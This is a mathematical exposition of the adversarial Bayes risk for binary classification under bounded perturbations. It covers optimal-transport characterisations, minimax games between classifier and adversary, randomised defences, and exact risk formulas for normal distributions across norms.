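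The difficult step is to prove the converse, that some optimal pair of functions comes from a classifier. An optimal coupling is cyclically monotone, meaning that no exchange of partners within a finite group of pairs can lower the total cost. Bhagoji and colleagues build a chain from each point whose partner is out of reach, moving to the points of the other class within reach, then to the partners of those points, and so on. If a chain starting from a label-0 point met one starting from a label-1 point, exchanging partners along the joined chains would lower the cost from 2 to at most 1, which contradicts optimality. Chains from the two classes therefore never meet, and the sets of points they reach define functions with values 0 and 1, which in turn define a classifier.

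On finite sets, this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem on the largest matching in a bipartite graph, and computing D_ε for two samples of equal size is a matching problem. The longer proof yields more than the one by set inclusions, because it covers all measurable classifiers at once and produces a classifier that attains the minimum. Pydi and Jog's first version restricts the regions to closed sets. They observe that restricting the earlier theorem in this way would give only an inequality between the two suprema, but their argument shows that equality still holds.

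### Where the proof needs midpoints

The two inequalities in the proof require different properties of the space. The second, S ≥ D_ε, requires (A⊕ε)⊕ε to lie inside A⊕2ε, which follows from the triangle inequality in any metric space. The first requires the reverse inclusion, which means that every point within 2ε of a set must be reachable from the set in two steps of length at most ε. In a normed space, the midpoint can serve as the intermediate point, but other metric spaces may not contain such a point.

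The smallest counterexample is a space with only two points, a and b, at distance 2ε, with all of p0 at a and all of p1 at b. An adversary with budget ε cannot move anything, since the only other point is too far away. The classifier that labels a as 0 and b as 1 therefore makes no errors, and the true risk is 0. But the only coupling pairs a with b, and the transport cost at a distance of exactly 2ε is zero, so D_ε is 0 and the formula gives a risk of ½.

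Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper states that the two suprema are equal in all complete separable metric spaces, which include the two-point space. But their proof splits an expansion by 2ε into two expansions by ε, so the statement needs an extra condition. The paper introduces such a condition, the midpoint property, for its later results. It requires any two points to have a third point halfway between them. Bhagoji and colleagues' version doesn't need this property, because their cost depends directly on whether the two neighbourhoods share a point. In the two-point space the neighbourhoods don't share a point, so the cost is 1 and the risk is correctly 0.

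Dohmatob has a lower bound that also holds without midpoints. It treats a pair of points as free only if the adversary can replace one with the other directly, so for attacks limited by distance the threshold is ε. In the two-point space this correctly gives 0. On a line the bound is too weak. For point masses at 0 and 1.5ε it also gives 0, but the risk is ½ because the adversary can move both points to the same place. Dohmatob notes that equality fails for general attacks and names distance attacks in complete separable spaces with midpoints as an exception, for which the threshold has to be 2ε. Such spaces include complete Riemannian manifolds and closed convex sets in ordinary space. Convex sets matter for images because images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a convex set.

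The proof only requires that any two points at most 2ε apart have some point within ε of both, which is weaker than requiring an exact midpoint. Bit strings, with distance measured by the number of differing bits, meet this condition whenever the budget ε is a whole number, so the formula holds for them. For example, two strings that differ in three places have no exact midpoint, but an adversary with a budget of two bits can make them identical by changing two of those bits in one string and the remaining one in the other.

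### Properties of the transport cost

At ε = 0, D_ε is the total variation distance, and the theorem gives the ordinary Bayes risk. As ε grows, D_ε never increases, because under any fixed coupling no more pairs lie beyond the threshold than before, so the adversarial Bayes risk never decreases. The risk is 0 whenever every label-0 input lies more than 2ε from every label-1 input.

D_ε is symmetric, but for ε > 0 it is not a distance between distributions. It can be 0 for distributions that differ, and it breaks the triangle inequality. Pydi and Jog show this with point masses at 0, 2ε and 4ε. The cost is 0 from the first to the second and 0 from the second to the third, but 1 from the first to the third. A weaker rule survives, in which the budgets add up:

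D_{ε+δ}(p, r) ≤ D_ε(p, q) + D_δ(q, r).

If X and Z are more than 2ε + 2δ apart, any Y is more than 2ε from X or more than 2δ from Z.

D_ε is 0 exactly when the W∞ distance between p0 and p1 is at most 2ε. If W∞ is at most 2ε, some coupling puts the two points of a pair within 2ε of each other with probability 1, so D_ε is 0. Conversely, if D_ε is 0, a coupling that attains the minimum has this property, so W∞ is at most 2ε. When D_ε is 0, the risk is ½, and no classifier does better than guessing. For N(0,1) and N(2,1), W∞ is 2, so D_ε reaches 0 at ε = 1, where every cut-off has a risk of ½.

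Pydi and Jog make an error on this point in one of their examples. They take p0 uniform between 0 and 1, p1 concentrated at 0, and ε = ¾, and give an adversarial Bayes risk of ⅜. But W∞ is 1 here, which is less than 2ε = 1.5, so their theorem gives ½. This also follows directly, because the adversary can move every input of either class to 0.5. The example was meant to show that an adversary with a limit on the average distance moved can do strictly more damage than one with the same limit on every input. It does show this with ε = 0.3. If the limit applies to every input, the adversary can't make label-0 inputs above 0.6 coincide with label-1 inputs, so D_ε is 0.4 and the risk is 0.3. The average distance between the two classes is 0.5, so an adversary that can move each class by an average of 0.3 can merge them completely and force a risk of ½.

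Because of these properties, D_ε accounts for distance, which total variation ignores. For point masses at 0 and 0.01, TV is 1, but D_ε drops to 0 once ε reaches 0.005. For the scaled sum of n coin tosses and N(0,1), TV is 1 for every n. But for any fixed ε above 0, D_ε tends to 0 as n grows, because convergence in distribution implies that there are couplings in which the two values are close with probability approaching 1. D_ε never reaches 0, since the normal distribution is unbounded and the sum is bounded, which makes W∞ infinite. So for any fixed perturbation budget, however small, no classifier does much better than guessing when n is large enough.

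Pydi and Jog show that, in a space with midpoints, D_ε is also the smallest total variation distance between a distribution the adversary can produce from p0 and one it can produce from p1.

### Lower bounds from Wasserstein distances

The p-Wasserstein distance W_p averages over a coupling instead of counting the pairs beyond a threshold. For p ≥ 1 it is

W_p(p0, p1) = ( min over couplings of E[ ‖X0 − X1‖^p ] )^{1/p}.

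Because this distance is well understood, a bound in terms of it can be convenient. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level is at most its average divided by that level. Applied to ‖X0 − X1‖^p and the level (2ε)^p, this gives, for every coupling,

P(‖X0 − X1‖ > 2ε) ≤ E[ ‖X0 − X1‖^p ] / (2ε)^p.

Taking the smallest value of each side over all couplings gives D_ε ≤ (W_p/2ε)^p, and the theorem turns this into Pydi and Jog's bound

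R*(ε) ≥ ½ [ 1 − ( W_p(p0, p1) / 2ε )^p ].

The bound is informative only if W_p is below 2ε. For N(0,1) and N(2,1), W_p is 2 for every p, for the same reason as W∞. With ε = 0.5, the bound is ½(1 − 2^p), which is −½ for p = 1 and lower for larger p. The bound is vacuous because risk is never negative, and the true risk here is 0.309. The bound becomes positive only when ε exceeds 1, where the risk is already ½. At ε = 1.5, the bound is 0.167 for p = 1 and 0.278 for p = 2.

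The Wasserstein bound does better when most of the probability needs to move very little. In the earlier pair, p0 puts all its mass at 0, while p1 puts 99% at 0 and 1% at 50. With ε = 1, D_ε is 0.01 and the risk is 0.495. W_1 is 0.5, so the bound for p = 1 is 0.375. W_2 is 5, and the bound for p = 2 is again vacuous, because squaring gives the rare long move too much weight. Pydi and Jog describe the Wasserstein bounds as often too loose for practical use, which is why they work with D_ε directly.

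### Unequal priors

Suppose now that label 0 is at least as common as label 1, and let T = π0/π1 be the ratio of the priors. The adversarial risk of a region A is π0 p0(A⊕ε) + π1 p1((Aᶜ)⊕ε), which we can write as

R_ε(A) = π1 [ 1 − ( p1(A⊖ε) − T p0(A⊕ε) ) ].

The set inclusions hold for any class weights, so the step from S to Strassen's formula is unchanged. We now need the supremum of p1(A) − T p0(A⊕2ε). Strassen's original theorem does not cover this case, because p1 has total mass 1 and T p0 has total mass T.

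Pydi and Jog supply the missing generalisation in their 2022 paper. When the masses are unequal, a coupling has to find a partner for all of the smaller mass but may leave some of the larger mass unused. The supremum then equals the lowest cost over all choices of the part to use:

sup over A of [ p1(A) − T p0(A⊕2ε) ] = min over q ≤ T p0 of D_ε(q, p1).

Here q is a probability distribution that gives no set more than T times its probability under p0. With equal priors, T is 1 and the only such distribution is p0 itself. The adversarial Bayes risk becomes

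R*(ε) = π1 [ 1 − min over q ≤ T p0 of D_ε(q, p1) ].

There are T label-0 inputs for each label-1 input, and q describes the label-0 inputs that are paired with label-1 inputs. The classifier makes at least one error on every pair whose inputs are within 2ε of each other. The risk is therefore the largest amount of probability that we can place in such pairs, after weighting each class by its prior. When ε = 0, only identical inputs can form pairs, so the risk is the overlap ∫ min{ π0 p0(x), π1 p1(x) } dx, which is the ordinary Bayes risk for unequal priors.

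As a check, let the priors be ¾ and ¼, so that T = 3, and suppose that W∞(p0, p1) is at most 2ε. Then q = p0 is allowed and D_ε(p0, p1) is 0, so the risk is ¼, the same as for a classifier that always answers 0. The equal-prior formula would wrongly give ½, which is higher than that classifier's risk.

With unequal priors, the risk can reach this ceiling even if W∞ is larger than 2ε. Let p0 be uniform between 0 and 3 and p1 uniform between 0 and 1, again with priors ¾ and ¼. Their W∞ distance is 2. But 3p0 has density 1 from 0 to 3, so q can equal p1, and the risk is ¼ even without an adversary.

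In the normal example with 90% of inputs labelled 0, the ordinary Bayes risk was about 0.070, compared with 0.10 for always answering 0. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can shift the two distributions to N(0.5,1) and N(1.5,1), whose weighted densities cross at about 3.20. The ordinary Bayes risk of the shifted pair is 0.0987, so no classifier has a lower adversarial risk on the original pair, and a cut-off at 3.20 attains this value. A perturbation of half a standard deviation therefore removes about 96% of the best classifier's advantage over always answering 0.

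## Is the adversarial Bayes risk the ordinary Bayes risk of some perturbed pair of distributions?

In any complete separable space where every two points have a midpoint, it is. An adversary with budget ε can turn p0 into any distribution p0′ within W∞ distance ε of it, and p1 into any p1′ within the same distance. The transport cost is the smallest total variation distance that the adversary can reach in this way:

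D_ε(p0, p1) = min { TV(p0′, p1′) : W∞(p0, p0′) ≤ ε and W∞(p1, p1′) ≤ ε }.

Since R*(ε) = ½ [ 1 − D_ε ], the adversarial Bayes risk is the ordinary Bayes risk of the hardest pair of distributions the adversary can create. Dohmatob proved a version of this in 2020, and Pydi and Jog used it in 2022 to analyse classification under attack as a game.

### Moving close pairs to their midpoints

The proof compares couplings. Suppose the adversary has produced p0′ and p1′. Some coupling of p0 and p0′ keeps X0 within ε of X0′, and another does the same for X1 and X1′. Join the two with a maximal coupling of p0′ and p1′, so that X0 leads to X0′, then to X1′, then to X1. Whenever X0′ and X1′ coincide, X0 and X1 are at most 2ε apart. Hence

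P(‖X0 − X1‖ > 2ε) ≤ P(X0′ ≠ X1′) = TV(p0′, p1′),

and no pair within the budget has a total variation distance below D_ε.

For the other direction, let (X0, X1) be an optimal coupling of p0 and p1. If X0 and X1 are at most 2ε apart, we move both to their midpoint. Otherwise we leave both unchanged. No input moves farther than ε, and afterwards the two points differ with probability D_ε, so the total variation distance between their distributions is at most D_ε.

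The midpoint must be a measurable function of the two endpoints, or the moved points would have no well-defined distribution. Dohmatob shows that such a function exists in every complete separable metric space with midpoints.

For N(0,1) and N(2,1) with ε = 0.5, the earlier shift to N(0.5,1) and N(1.5,1) gives a pair with total variation distance 1 − 2Q(0.5), about 0.383, and Bayes risk 0.309. No classifier can have a lower adversarial risk on the original pair, because the adversary can use this shift. The cut-off at 1 has this adversarial risk, so the cut-off and the shift are both optimal.

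The hardest pair need not be unique. The shift also moves the 38.3% of each class that has no partner within reach. The midpoint attack does not move those inputs, and it produces a different pair with the same total variation distance.

A single shift works here because the two distributions have the same shape. If p0 is uniform on [0, 1] and p1 is a point mass at 0, every pair of shifted copies still has total variation distance 1. To make the distributions overlap, the adversary has to move different inputs by different amounts. With ε = 0.3, it can move all label-1 inputs and every label-0 input in [0, 0.6] to the point 0.3. The distributions then overlap by 0.6, and the risk is 0.3.

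Sometimes the adversary also has to randomise. Let p0 be a point mass at 0, and let p1 have half its mass at −2ε and half at 2ε. If the adversary sends each label-0 input to −ε or ε with equal probability, and each label-1 input to the nearer of these two points, the distributions become identical and the risk is ½. Without randomising, it must send all label-0 inputs to one point, which at most half of the label-1 inputs can reach, so it can force a risk of only ¼. Dohmatob shows that this difference disappears when both distributions have densities. It also disappears when the adversary already knows the classifier, since it can then choose the most damaging point for each input.

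### A game with two orders of play

The last example depends on who moves first. In the game that Pydi and Jog study, one player chooses a decision region A and the other chooses p0′ and p1′ within the budget. The payoff is the error rate

r(A, p0′, p1′) = ½ [ p0′(A) + p1′(Aᶜ) ],

which the classifier wants to make small and the adversary wants to make large. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

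If the classifier moves first, the adversary can tailor its attack to A. The outcome is the smallest value over A of the largest payoff, which is the adversarial Bayes risk. If the adversary moves first, the classifier can respond with the Bayes classifier for the perturbed pair, and the outcome is the Bayes risk of the hardest pair. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so in any such game the second outcome is at most the first. The shortest-distance formula makes them equal:

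max over (p0′, p1′) of min over A of r = inf over A of max over (p0′, p1′) of r.

This is a minimax theorem. It implies that an adversary who has to commit to one attack before seeing the classifier can do as much damage as one who chooses the attack after seeing it.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a region A\* and a pair (p0\*, p1\*) such that neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. "Pure" means that neither player draws its strategy at random, although p0\* may itself spread inputs from one point over several. An equilibrium requires more than the minimax equality, since both players must have a choice that attains their best value. Pydi and Jog's guarantees depend on the space:

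| Setting | Both orders give the same value | A hardest pair exists | A best region exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean space, any priors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Space with midpoints, equal priors | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Space with midpoints, unequal priors | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

In all three settings, for any δ above 0, there are choices from which neither player can gain more than δ by changing their own choice. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, strengthen the Euclidean result by showing that the best region can be a Borel set. They also say their theorem removes an assumption that the distributions have densities, but the 2022 text of Pydi and Jog's theorem does not state that assumption.

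The game depends less on midpoints than D_ε does. In the earlier two-point space, both orders of play give the true risk of 0, while the formula with D_ε gives a different value. The proof above still works if we replace the midpoint with any point within reach of both inputs, provided that the choice is measurable. It then yields Bhagoji and colleagues' transport cost instead of D_ε.

Frank gives a test for whether a proposed region and pair are both optimal. They are exactly when two conditions hold:

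1. The pair does the most damage possible to this region: p0\*(A) = p0(A⊕ε) and p1\*(Aᶜ) = p1((Aᶜ)⊕ε).
2. The region is a Bayes classifier for the pair, so it gives almost every point the label that is more likely under p0\* and p1\*.

The normal example passes. N(0.5,1) assigns probability Q(0.5) to the region above 1, and N(0,1) assigns the same probability to that region's expansion, the region above 0.5. The same holds for the other class by symmetry, and the shifted densities cross at 1.

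Both conditions are necessary. Dohmatob concludes from the shortest-distance formula that practitioners should train in the ordinary way on adversarially augmented data, instead of training adversarially on the original data. The formula guarantees that the best error rate on the hardest pair equals the adversarial Bayes risk, but not that every classifier with this error rate is robust. Suppose all label-0 inputs are at 0, all label-1 inputs are at 10, and ε = 1. Leaving every input in place is then an optimal attack, because no attack can cause an error against a cut-off at 5. A classifier that gives the label 0 only to the point 0 also makes no errors on this pair, but its adversarial risk is ½, because any small move of a label-0 input causes an error. This classifier satisfies the second condition but not the first.

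### Least favourable pairs in robust hypothesis testing

Statisticians studied a similar game, robust hypothesis testing, long before adversarial examples. The statistician must decide which of two distributions produced an observation, knowing only that each distribution lies in some set, such as all distributions within a given total variation distance of a reference distribution. A least favourable pair consists of one distribution from each set, chosen so that an optimal test for this pair performs at least as well on every other pair from the two sets. In adversarial classification, the sets are the W∞ balls around p0 and p1.

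In 1973, Peter Huber and Volker Strassen proved that least favourable pairs exist when the sets have a certain structure. For a set of distributions, let v(A) be the largest probability that any of them gives to A. This function is a capacity, which behaves somewhat like a probability but need not add up over disjoint sets. It is 2-alternating if

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all A and B. For the W∞ ball around p, v(A) is p(A⊕ε), and Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space this is a 2-alternating capacity. The inequality follows from two facts about expansions. The expansion of A ∪ B is the union of the two expansions, while the expansion of A ∩ B lies inside their intersection and may be smaller. With ε = 1, A = {0} and B = {1}, for example, the adversary can push an input at 0.5 into either set, but it cannot push it into A ∩ B, which is empty.

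Huber and Strassen's theorem then gives both the hardest pair and the best region, which is how Pydi and Jog obtain the equilibrium in Euclidean space. This approach does not work in general spaces, because some expansions there have no well-defined probability, so Pydi and Jog use the midpoint argument instead.

A least favourable pair in Huber and Strassen's sense is the hardest pair to classify whatever the priors are. The shifted normal pair has this property because the shift is the most damaging attack on every cut-off. The midpoint pair lacks it, since its Bayes risk is only about 0.091 when 90% of inputs have label 0, while the shifted pair's is 0.0987, the adversarial Bayes risk calculated earlier. An adversary that has to commit to an attack without knowing the priors should therefore choose the shift.

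### Why a penalised adversary has no equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove that their game has no pure Nash equilibrium and infer that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. Their adversary has the same limit ε on each move, but its payoff is the error rate minus a penalty of λ times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved, with λ between 0 and 1.

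Such an adversary moves an input only if the move causes an error. In the normal example with ε = 0.5 and a cut-off at 1, an adversary penalized for each input it moves pushes label-0 inputs between 0.5 and 1 to just above the cut-off, and label-1 inputs between 1 and 1.5 to just below it. This affects about 15% of the inputs and raises the error rate to 0.309, the same as if it had shifted every input. But every input now between 0.5 and 1 has label 1, and every input between 1 and 1.5 has label 0, so a classifier that swaps its labels in these two bands lowers the error rate on the attacked data to 0.067, less than half the Bayes risk without an attack. The adversary then has a better attack on the new classifier, and Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of classifier and attack is stable.

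Without a penalty, the adversary can also move inputs even when doing so causes no additional errors. The shift moves label-0 inputs from below 0.5 into the gap, so label 0 remains more likely everywhere below the cut-off. Pinot and colleagues recognise this equilibrium but call it trivial and pathological, since a real attacker would have no reason to make such moves.

Both theorems are correct because they concern different games. The penalty removes the equilibrium, but a small penalty barely changes the value of the game. If the penalty is λ times the share of inputs moved, it is at most λ, so for distributions with densities the game's values under the two orders of play differ by at most λ. Pinot and colleagues also conclude that committing to an attack in advance is always strictly worse for the adversary. The absence of an equilibrium alone does not prove this, since the two values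 could be equal even if one of the players has no choice that attains them.

### Randomised classifiers do not lower the risk

Another possible defence is to randomise the classifier. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) notes that randomised defences have worked in some settings but lack theoretical support. When there are two classes and a limit on how far the adversary can move each point, randomising cannot lower the best achievable risk.

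Let f(x) be the probability with which a randomised classifier gives the label 1 to x. The adversary knows f but does not see the outcome of the random draw. Against a label-0 input it looks for the highest value of f within distance ε, and against a label-1 input for the lowest. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, let A_t be the set of points where f exceeds t. The highest value of f in a ball is the share of thresholds t for which the ball contains a point of A_t. The same reasoning applies to the lowest value, so

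R_ε(f) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of R_ε(A_t) dt.

The risk of the randomised classifier is an average of the risks of its threshold sets, so at least one of those sets has a risk no higher than the average. A deterministic classifier can use that set as its decision region. With three or more classes this argument fails, and randomising can help.

A mixture can still outperform each of the classifiers it combines. Suppose ε = 1 and a label-0 input is at 0. One classifier assigns label 1 only to the point −1, and another assigns it only to the point 1. The adversary can always fool either classifier alone. If the defender picks one of the two at random, the adversary must guess which one and succeeds half the time. But the threshold sets of this mixture are the union and the intersection of the two regions. The intersection is empty, so the classifier that assigns label 1 only there labels every point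 0 and never mislabels the input.

Pinot and colleagues study a game that penalises the attacker by λ for moving an input, and prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better. This does not contradict the threshold argument. Their mixture uses the original classifier with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ, and a second classifier otherwise. An attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attacker does better by leaving the input alone. As λ approaches 0, the range of allowed α shrinks to nothing.

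They also tested a mixture of two neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The mixture classified 55% of the images correctly under a strong attack with perturbations of maximum norm at most 0.031, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The two-class result does not rule out such gains, because it concerns the best possible classifier, and trained networks may be far from optimal.

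### Adversaries with an average budget

The threshold argument also fails if the budget limits only the average distance moved. A W1 adversary can replace p0 and p1 with any distributions within W1 distance ε of them, so it is at least as strong as the pointwise adversary. More generally, the W_p distance never decreases as p grows, so for the same ε, an adversary with a smaller p can choose any distribution available to one with a larger p.

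With p0 uniform on [0, 1], p1 a point mass at 0, and ε = 0.3, the W1 adversary can force a risk of ½, while the pointwise adversary can force only 0.3. The W1 adversary can do this by halving every label-0 input and spreading the label-1 inputs evenly over [0, 0.5], which moves each class by 0.25 on average. An input at 1 moves by 0.5, which exceeds the pointwise limit of 0.3.

A W_p adversary needs a budget of half the W_p distance between the two classes to merge them completely. That budget is 0.25 for p = 1, about 0.289 for p = 2, and 0.5 for the pointwise adversary.

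With a smaller budget, the order of play also matters. At ε = 0.04, the pointwise adversary forces a risk of only 0.04. A W1 adversary that moves first can halve the values of the label-0 inputs below 0.4 and spread 40% of the label-1 inputs over [0, 0.2]. These changes move each class by 0.04 on average and make the distributions overlap by 0.4, so the risk is 0.2.

A deterministic classifier does worse if it is fixed before the adversary acts. The best one assigns label 1 to every input up to 0.2. The adversary can then move the label-0 inputs between 0.2 and about 0.483 into this region and a fifth of the label-1 inputs out of it, for a risk of about 0.341. A randomised classifier can bring the risk back to 0.2 by lowering the probability of label 1 linearly from 1 at 0 to 0 at 0.4. Since this probability changes by at most 2.5 per unit of distance, an average move of 0.04 can raise the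 error in each class by at most 0.1. The error rates are then at most 0.3 for label 0 and 0.1 for label 1, which average to 0.2.

Under a pointwise limit, each input has one destination that is the most damaging for every threshold. A W1 adversary must allocate its budget across inputs, and the best allocation depends on the threshold. Against a randomised classifier it must choose a single allocation, so such a classifier can have lower risk than every threshold set.

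## For which distributions can the risk be calculated exactly?

Exact formulas exist for normal distributions that share a covariance, in any number of dimensions and for any norm. They also exist for some one-dimensional families: normal distributions with different variances, uniform distributions and symmetric triangular distributions. Most of the proofs trap D_ε between a coupling and a decision region. D_ε is a minimum over couplings, so every coupling gives an upper bound, and every region A gives a lower bound:

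p1(A⊖ε) − p0(A⊕ε) ≤ D_ε ≤ P(‖X0 − X1‖ > 2ε).

If a coupling and a region give the same number, that number is D_ε and both are optimal, as in the medical test without an adversary.

### Finding a region and a coupling

Pydi and Jog use this method for all their examples and remark that the region is easy to guess, while the coupling is the hard part. On the real line, a balance condition suggests the region. Suppose a classifier switches from label 0 to label 1 at a point t. Moving t slightly to the right protects the label-0 inputs near t − ε and exposes the label-1 inputs near t + ε. At the best boundary these effects cancel, so

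p0(t − ε) = p1(t + ε).

When ε = 0, this is the point where the density curves cross. Frank adds a condition on the slopes of the densities, which excludes boundaries where the risk is at a maximum instead of a minimum.

On the line, the quantile coupling pairs the lowest tenth of one distribution with the lowest tenth of the other, and so on. It minimizes the average cost when the cost is a strictly convex function of the difference between the two points. It may not do so for D_ε, whose cost is not convex because a pair just beyond 2ε costs as much as a pair far beyond it. For N(0,1) and N(1,1) with ε = 0.1, the quantile coupling puts every pair 1 apart and gives an upper bound of 1 on D_ε, but D_ε is 0.311. A better coupling leaves some pairs far apart to bring the others within 2ε.

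The quantile coupling determines when D_ε is zero. Pydi and Jog prove that, for distributions with densities, this happens exactly when every quantile of one is within 2ε of the same quantile of the other. The smallest budget that raises the risk to ½ is therefore half the largest gap between matching quantiles.

### Normal distributions with equal variance

For N(0,1) and N(2,1), the cut-off at 1 has an adversarial risk of Q(1 − ε). To show that no classifier does better, Pydi and Jog shift the density curve of N(2,1) to the left by 2ε and take the area where it overlaps the curve of N(0,1). The shifted curve belongs to N(2 − 2ε, 1), so the overlap has area 2Q(1 − ε). Moving this part of N(0,1) to the right by 2ε places it under the original curve of N(2,1), so each of its points can be paired with a point exactly 2ε away. The remaining mass can be paired in any way. This coupling gives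 D_ε ≤ 1 − 2Q(1 − ε), so no classifier has an adversarial risk below Q(1 − ε).

For budgets up to 1, the earlier table for this cut-off therefore also gives the adversarial Bayes risk. At ε = 0.25, which the table leaves out, the risk is about 0.227. For general means μ0 < μ1 and a common standard deviation σ, the formula is

R*(ε) = Q( ( (μ1 − μ0)/2 − ε ) / σ )

as long as ε is at most half the distance between the means. For larger budgets the risk is ½, and a constant classifier is optimal.

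### Many dimensions and other norms

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem in d dimensions for two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ and an adversary whose budget is measured in any norm. With the origin midway between the means, label-1 inputs have mean μ and label-0 inputs have mean −μ.

The adversary can subtract a vector z from every label-1 input and add it to every label-0 input, provided that ‖z‖ ≤ ε. Both distributions keep their shape, and the half-difference shrinks from μ to μ − z. The ordinary Bayes risk of the shifted pair is Q(α), where α is the length of the new half-difference in units that account for the covariance. The adversary wants this length to be as small as possible:

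α\* = min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ).

The adversarial Bayes risk is R*(ε) = Q(α\*). The minimisation is convex because the length is a convex function of z and the allowed vectors z form a convex set. Any local minimum is therefore global, and standard software can find it even in many dimensions.

The corresponding coupling shifts both classes by the best vector z\* and then applies the maximal coupling to the shifted distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues call this "translate and pair in place". The coupling shows that the risk is at least Q(α\*).

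The matching region is a half-space. Let w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z\*), and assign label 1 where wᵀx is positive. The adversary can change wᵀx by at most ε‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of wᵀv over all vectors v of norm at most 1. The adversarial risk of this half-space is

Q( ( wᵀμ − ε‖w‖\* ) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

If some allowed z had a larger wᵀz than z\* does, a small step from z\* towards it would shorten the half-difference further. So z\* maximises wᵀz, which gives wᵀz\* = ε‖w‖\*. The numerator is then wᵀ(μ − z\*), which equals the square of α\*, and the denominator is α\*, so the risk is Q(α\*). If μ lies within the budget, α\* is 0 and the risk is ½, which a constant classifier attains.

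*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) covers unequal priors, for which the best classifier is again linear. The shift by z\* is the most damaging attack on every half-space with normal vector w, wherever its cut-off lies, so it remains optimal. With T = π0/π1 and α\* above 0, the risk is

π0 Q( α\* + ln T / (2α\*) ) + π1 Q( α\* − ln T / (2α\*) ).

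### How the norm and the dimension matter

The same budget can have a negligible effect in one norm and a severe effect in another. Suppose inputs have 100 independent coordinates with unit variance, and the half-difference between the means is 0.1 in each coordinate. The Euclidean length of μ is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, so the ordinary Bayes risk is again 0.159. The table compares a budget of 0.05 in three norms.

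| Norm | What the budget limits | Shift per coordinate | α\* | Adversarial Bayes risk | Budget that forces a risk of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes | 0.0005 | 0.995 | 0.160 | 10 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | Straight-line distance | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.171 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ (maximum) | Largest single change | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets the adversary change all 100 coordinates by 0.05 at once, which is a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

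The gap between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets needed to merge the classes widens with the dimension. Suppose μ has Euclidean length 1, spread equally over d coordinates, so that each has a half-difference of 1/√d. As d grows, the ordinary risk and the ℓ2 budget needed stay the same, but the ℓ∞ budget needed falls as 1/√d, reaching 0.01 at 10,000 coordinates. The ℓ∞ budget needed doesn't fall if every added coordinate has the same half-difference as the others. With a half-difference of 0.1 in each coordinate, α\* under an ℓ∞ budget of ε < 0.1 is (0.1 − ε)√d, which grows with d. For ε = 0.05 and 400 coordinates, the adversarial risk is 0.159, equal to the ordinary risk when μ has length 1.

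The norm also determines whether making a classifier robust reduces its accuracy on unperturbed data. If the adversary's norm is Euclidean and Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, the best attack moves each class straight towards the other's mean. Then α\* = (‖μ‖ − ε)/σ, and the ordinary Bayes classifier remains optimal until ε reaches ‖μ‖, when the attack can make the two classes identical. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the ordinary classifier remains optimal in this way whenever the adversary's norm has the same shape as the norm defined by the covariance. When the shapes differ, the best classifier can depend on ε.

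Under an ℓ∞ budget with independent coordinates, the adversary reduces each half-difference by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than ε. Suppose that one coordinate has a half-difference of 1, another 100 have 0.1 each, and all variances are 1. The weak coordinates together are as informative as the strong one. The Bayes classifier uses them all and has an error rate of 0.079. A budget of 0.1 reduces the weak half-differences to zero, so the best classifier against this adversary uses only the strong coordinate. Its adversarial risk is 0.184, compared with 0.262 for the Bayes classifier, but its error rate on unperturbed inputs is 0.159, about twice the minimum. Bhagoji and colleagues describe features like the weak coordinates as useful but non-robust, and attribute them to the mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data.

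A Euclidean budget can have a similar effect when the variances differ. Suppose two independent coordinates each have a half-difference of 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Without an adversary, the best classifier gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second. With a budget of about 0.54, the best attack shifts the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, because a shift raises the risk more where there is less noise. The best classifier then gives the first coordinate only 2.5 times the weight of the second, and the risk rises from 0.132 to 0.261.

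### Normal distributions with different variances

Two normal distributions with the same mean can be distinguished if one is wider. Let p0 have standard deviation 1 and p1 standard deviation 2, both with mean 0. Inputs near 0 are more likely to have label 0, and inputs far from 0 are more likely to have label 1, so the natural region A consists of all points at least some distance m from 0.

The adversary can push label-0 inputs into A if they are at least m − ε from 0, and label-1 inputs out of A if they are less than m + ε from 0. The risk is therefore

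R_ε(A) = Q(m − ε) + ½ − Q( (m + ε)/2 ).

The balance condition is p1(m + ε) = p0(m − ε). Taking logarithms turns it into a quadratic equation,

3m² − 10εm + 3ε² = 8 ln 2,

whose larger root is m = [ 5ε + √(16ε² + 24 ln 2) ] / 3. Frank gives the general version of this formula, for any two variances and with unequal priors.

| Budget ε | Best boundary m | Adversarial Bayes risk | Risk with the boundary left at 1.36 |
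|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.408 | 0.423 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.455 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.494 | 0.741 |

The boundary moves outwards as the budget grows. Near the old boundary, the narrow distribution is much denser on the inner side than the wide one is on the outer side, so protecting label-0 inputs matters more. At ε = 0.25, the boundary moves by 0.46, nearly twice the budget. The new classifier has an error rate of 0.353 on unperturbed inputs, slightly above the minimum of 0.339.

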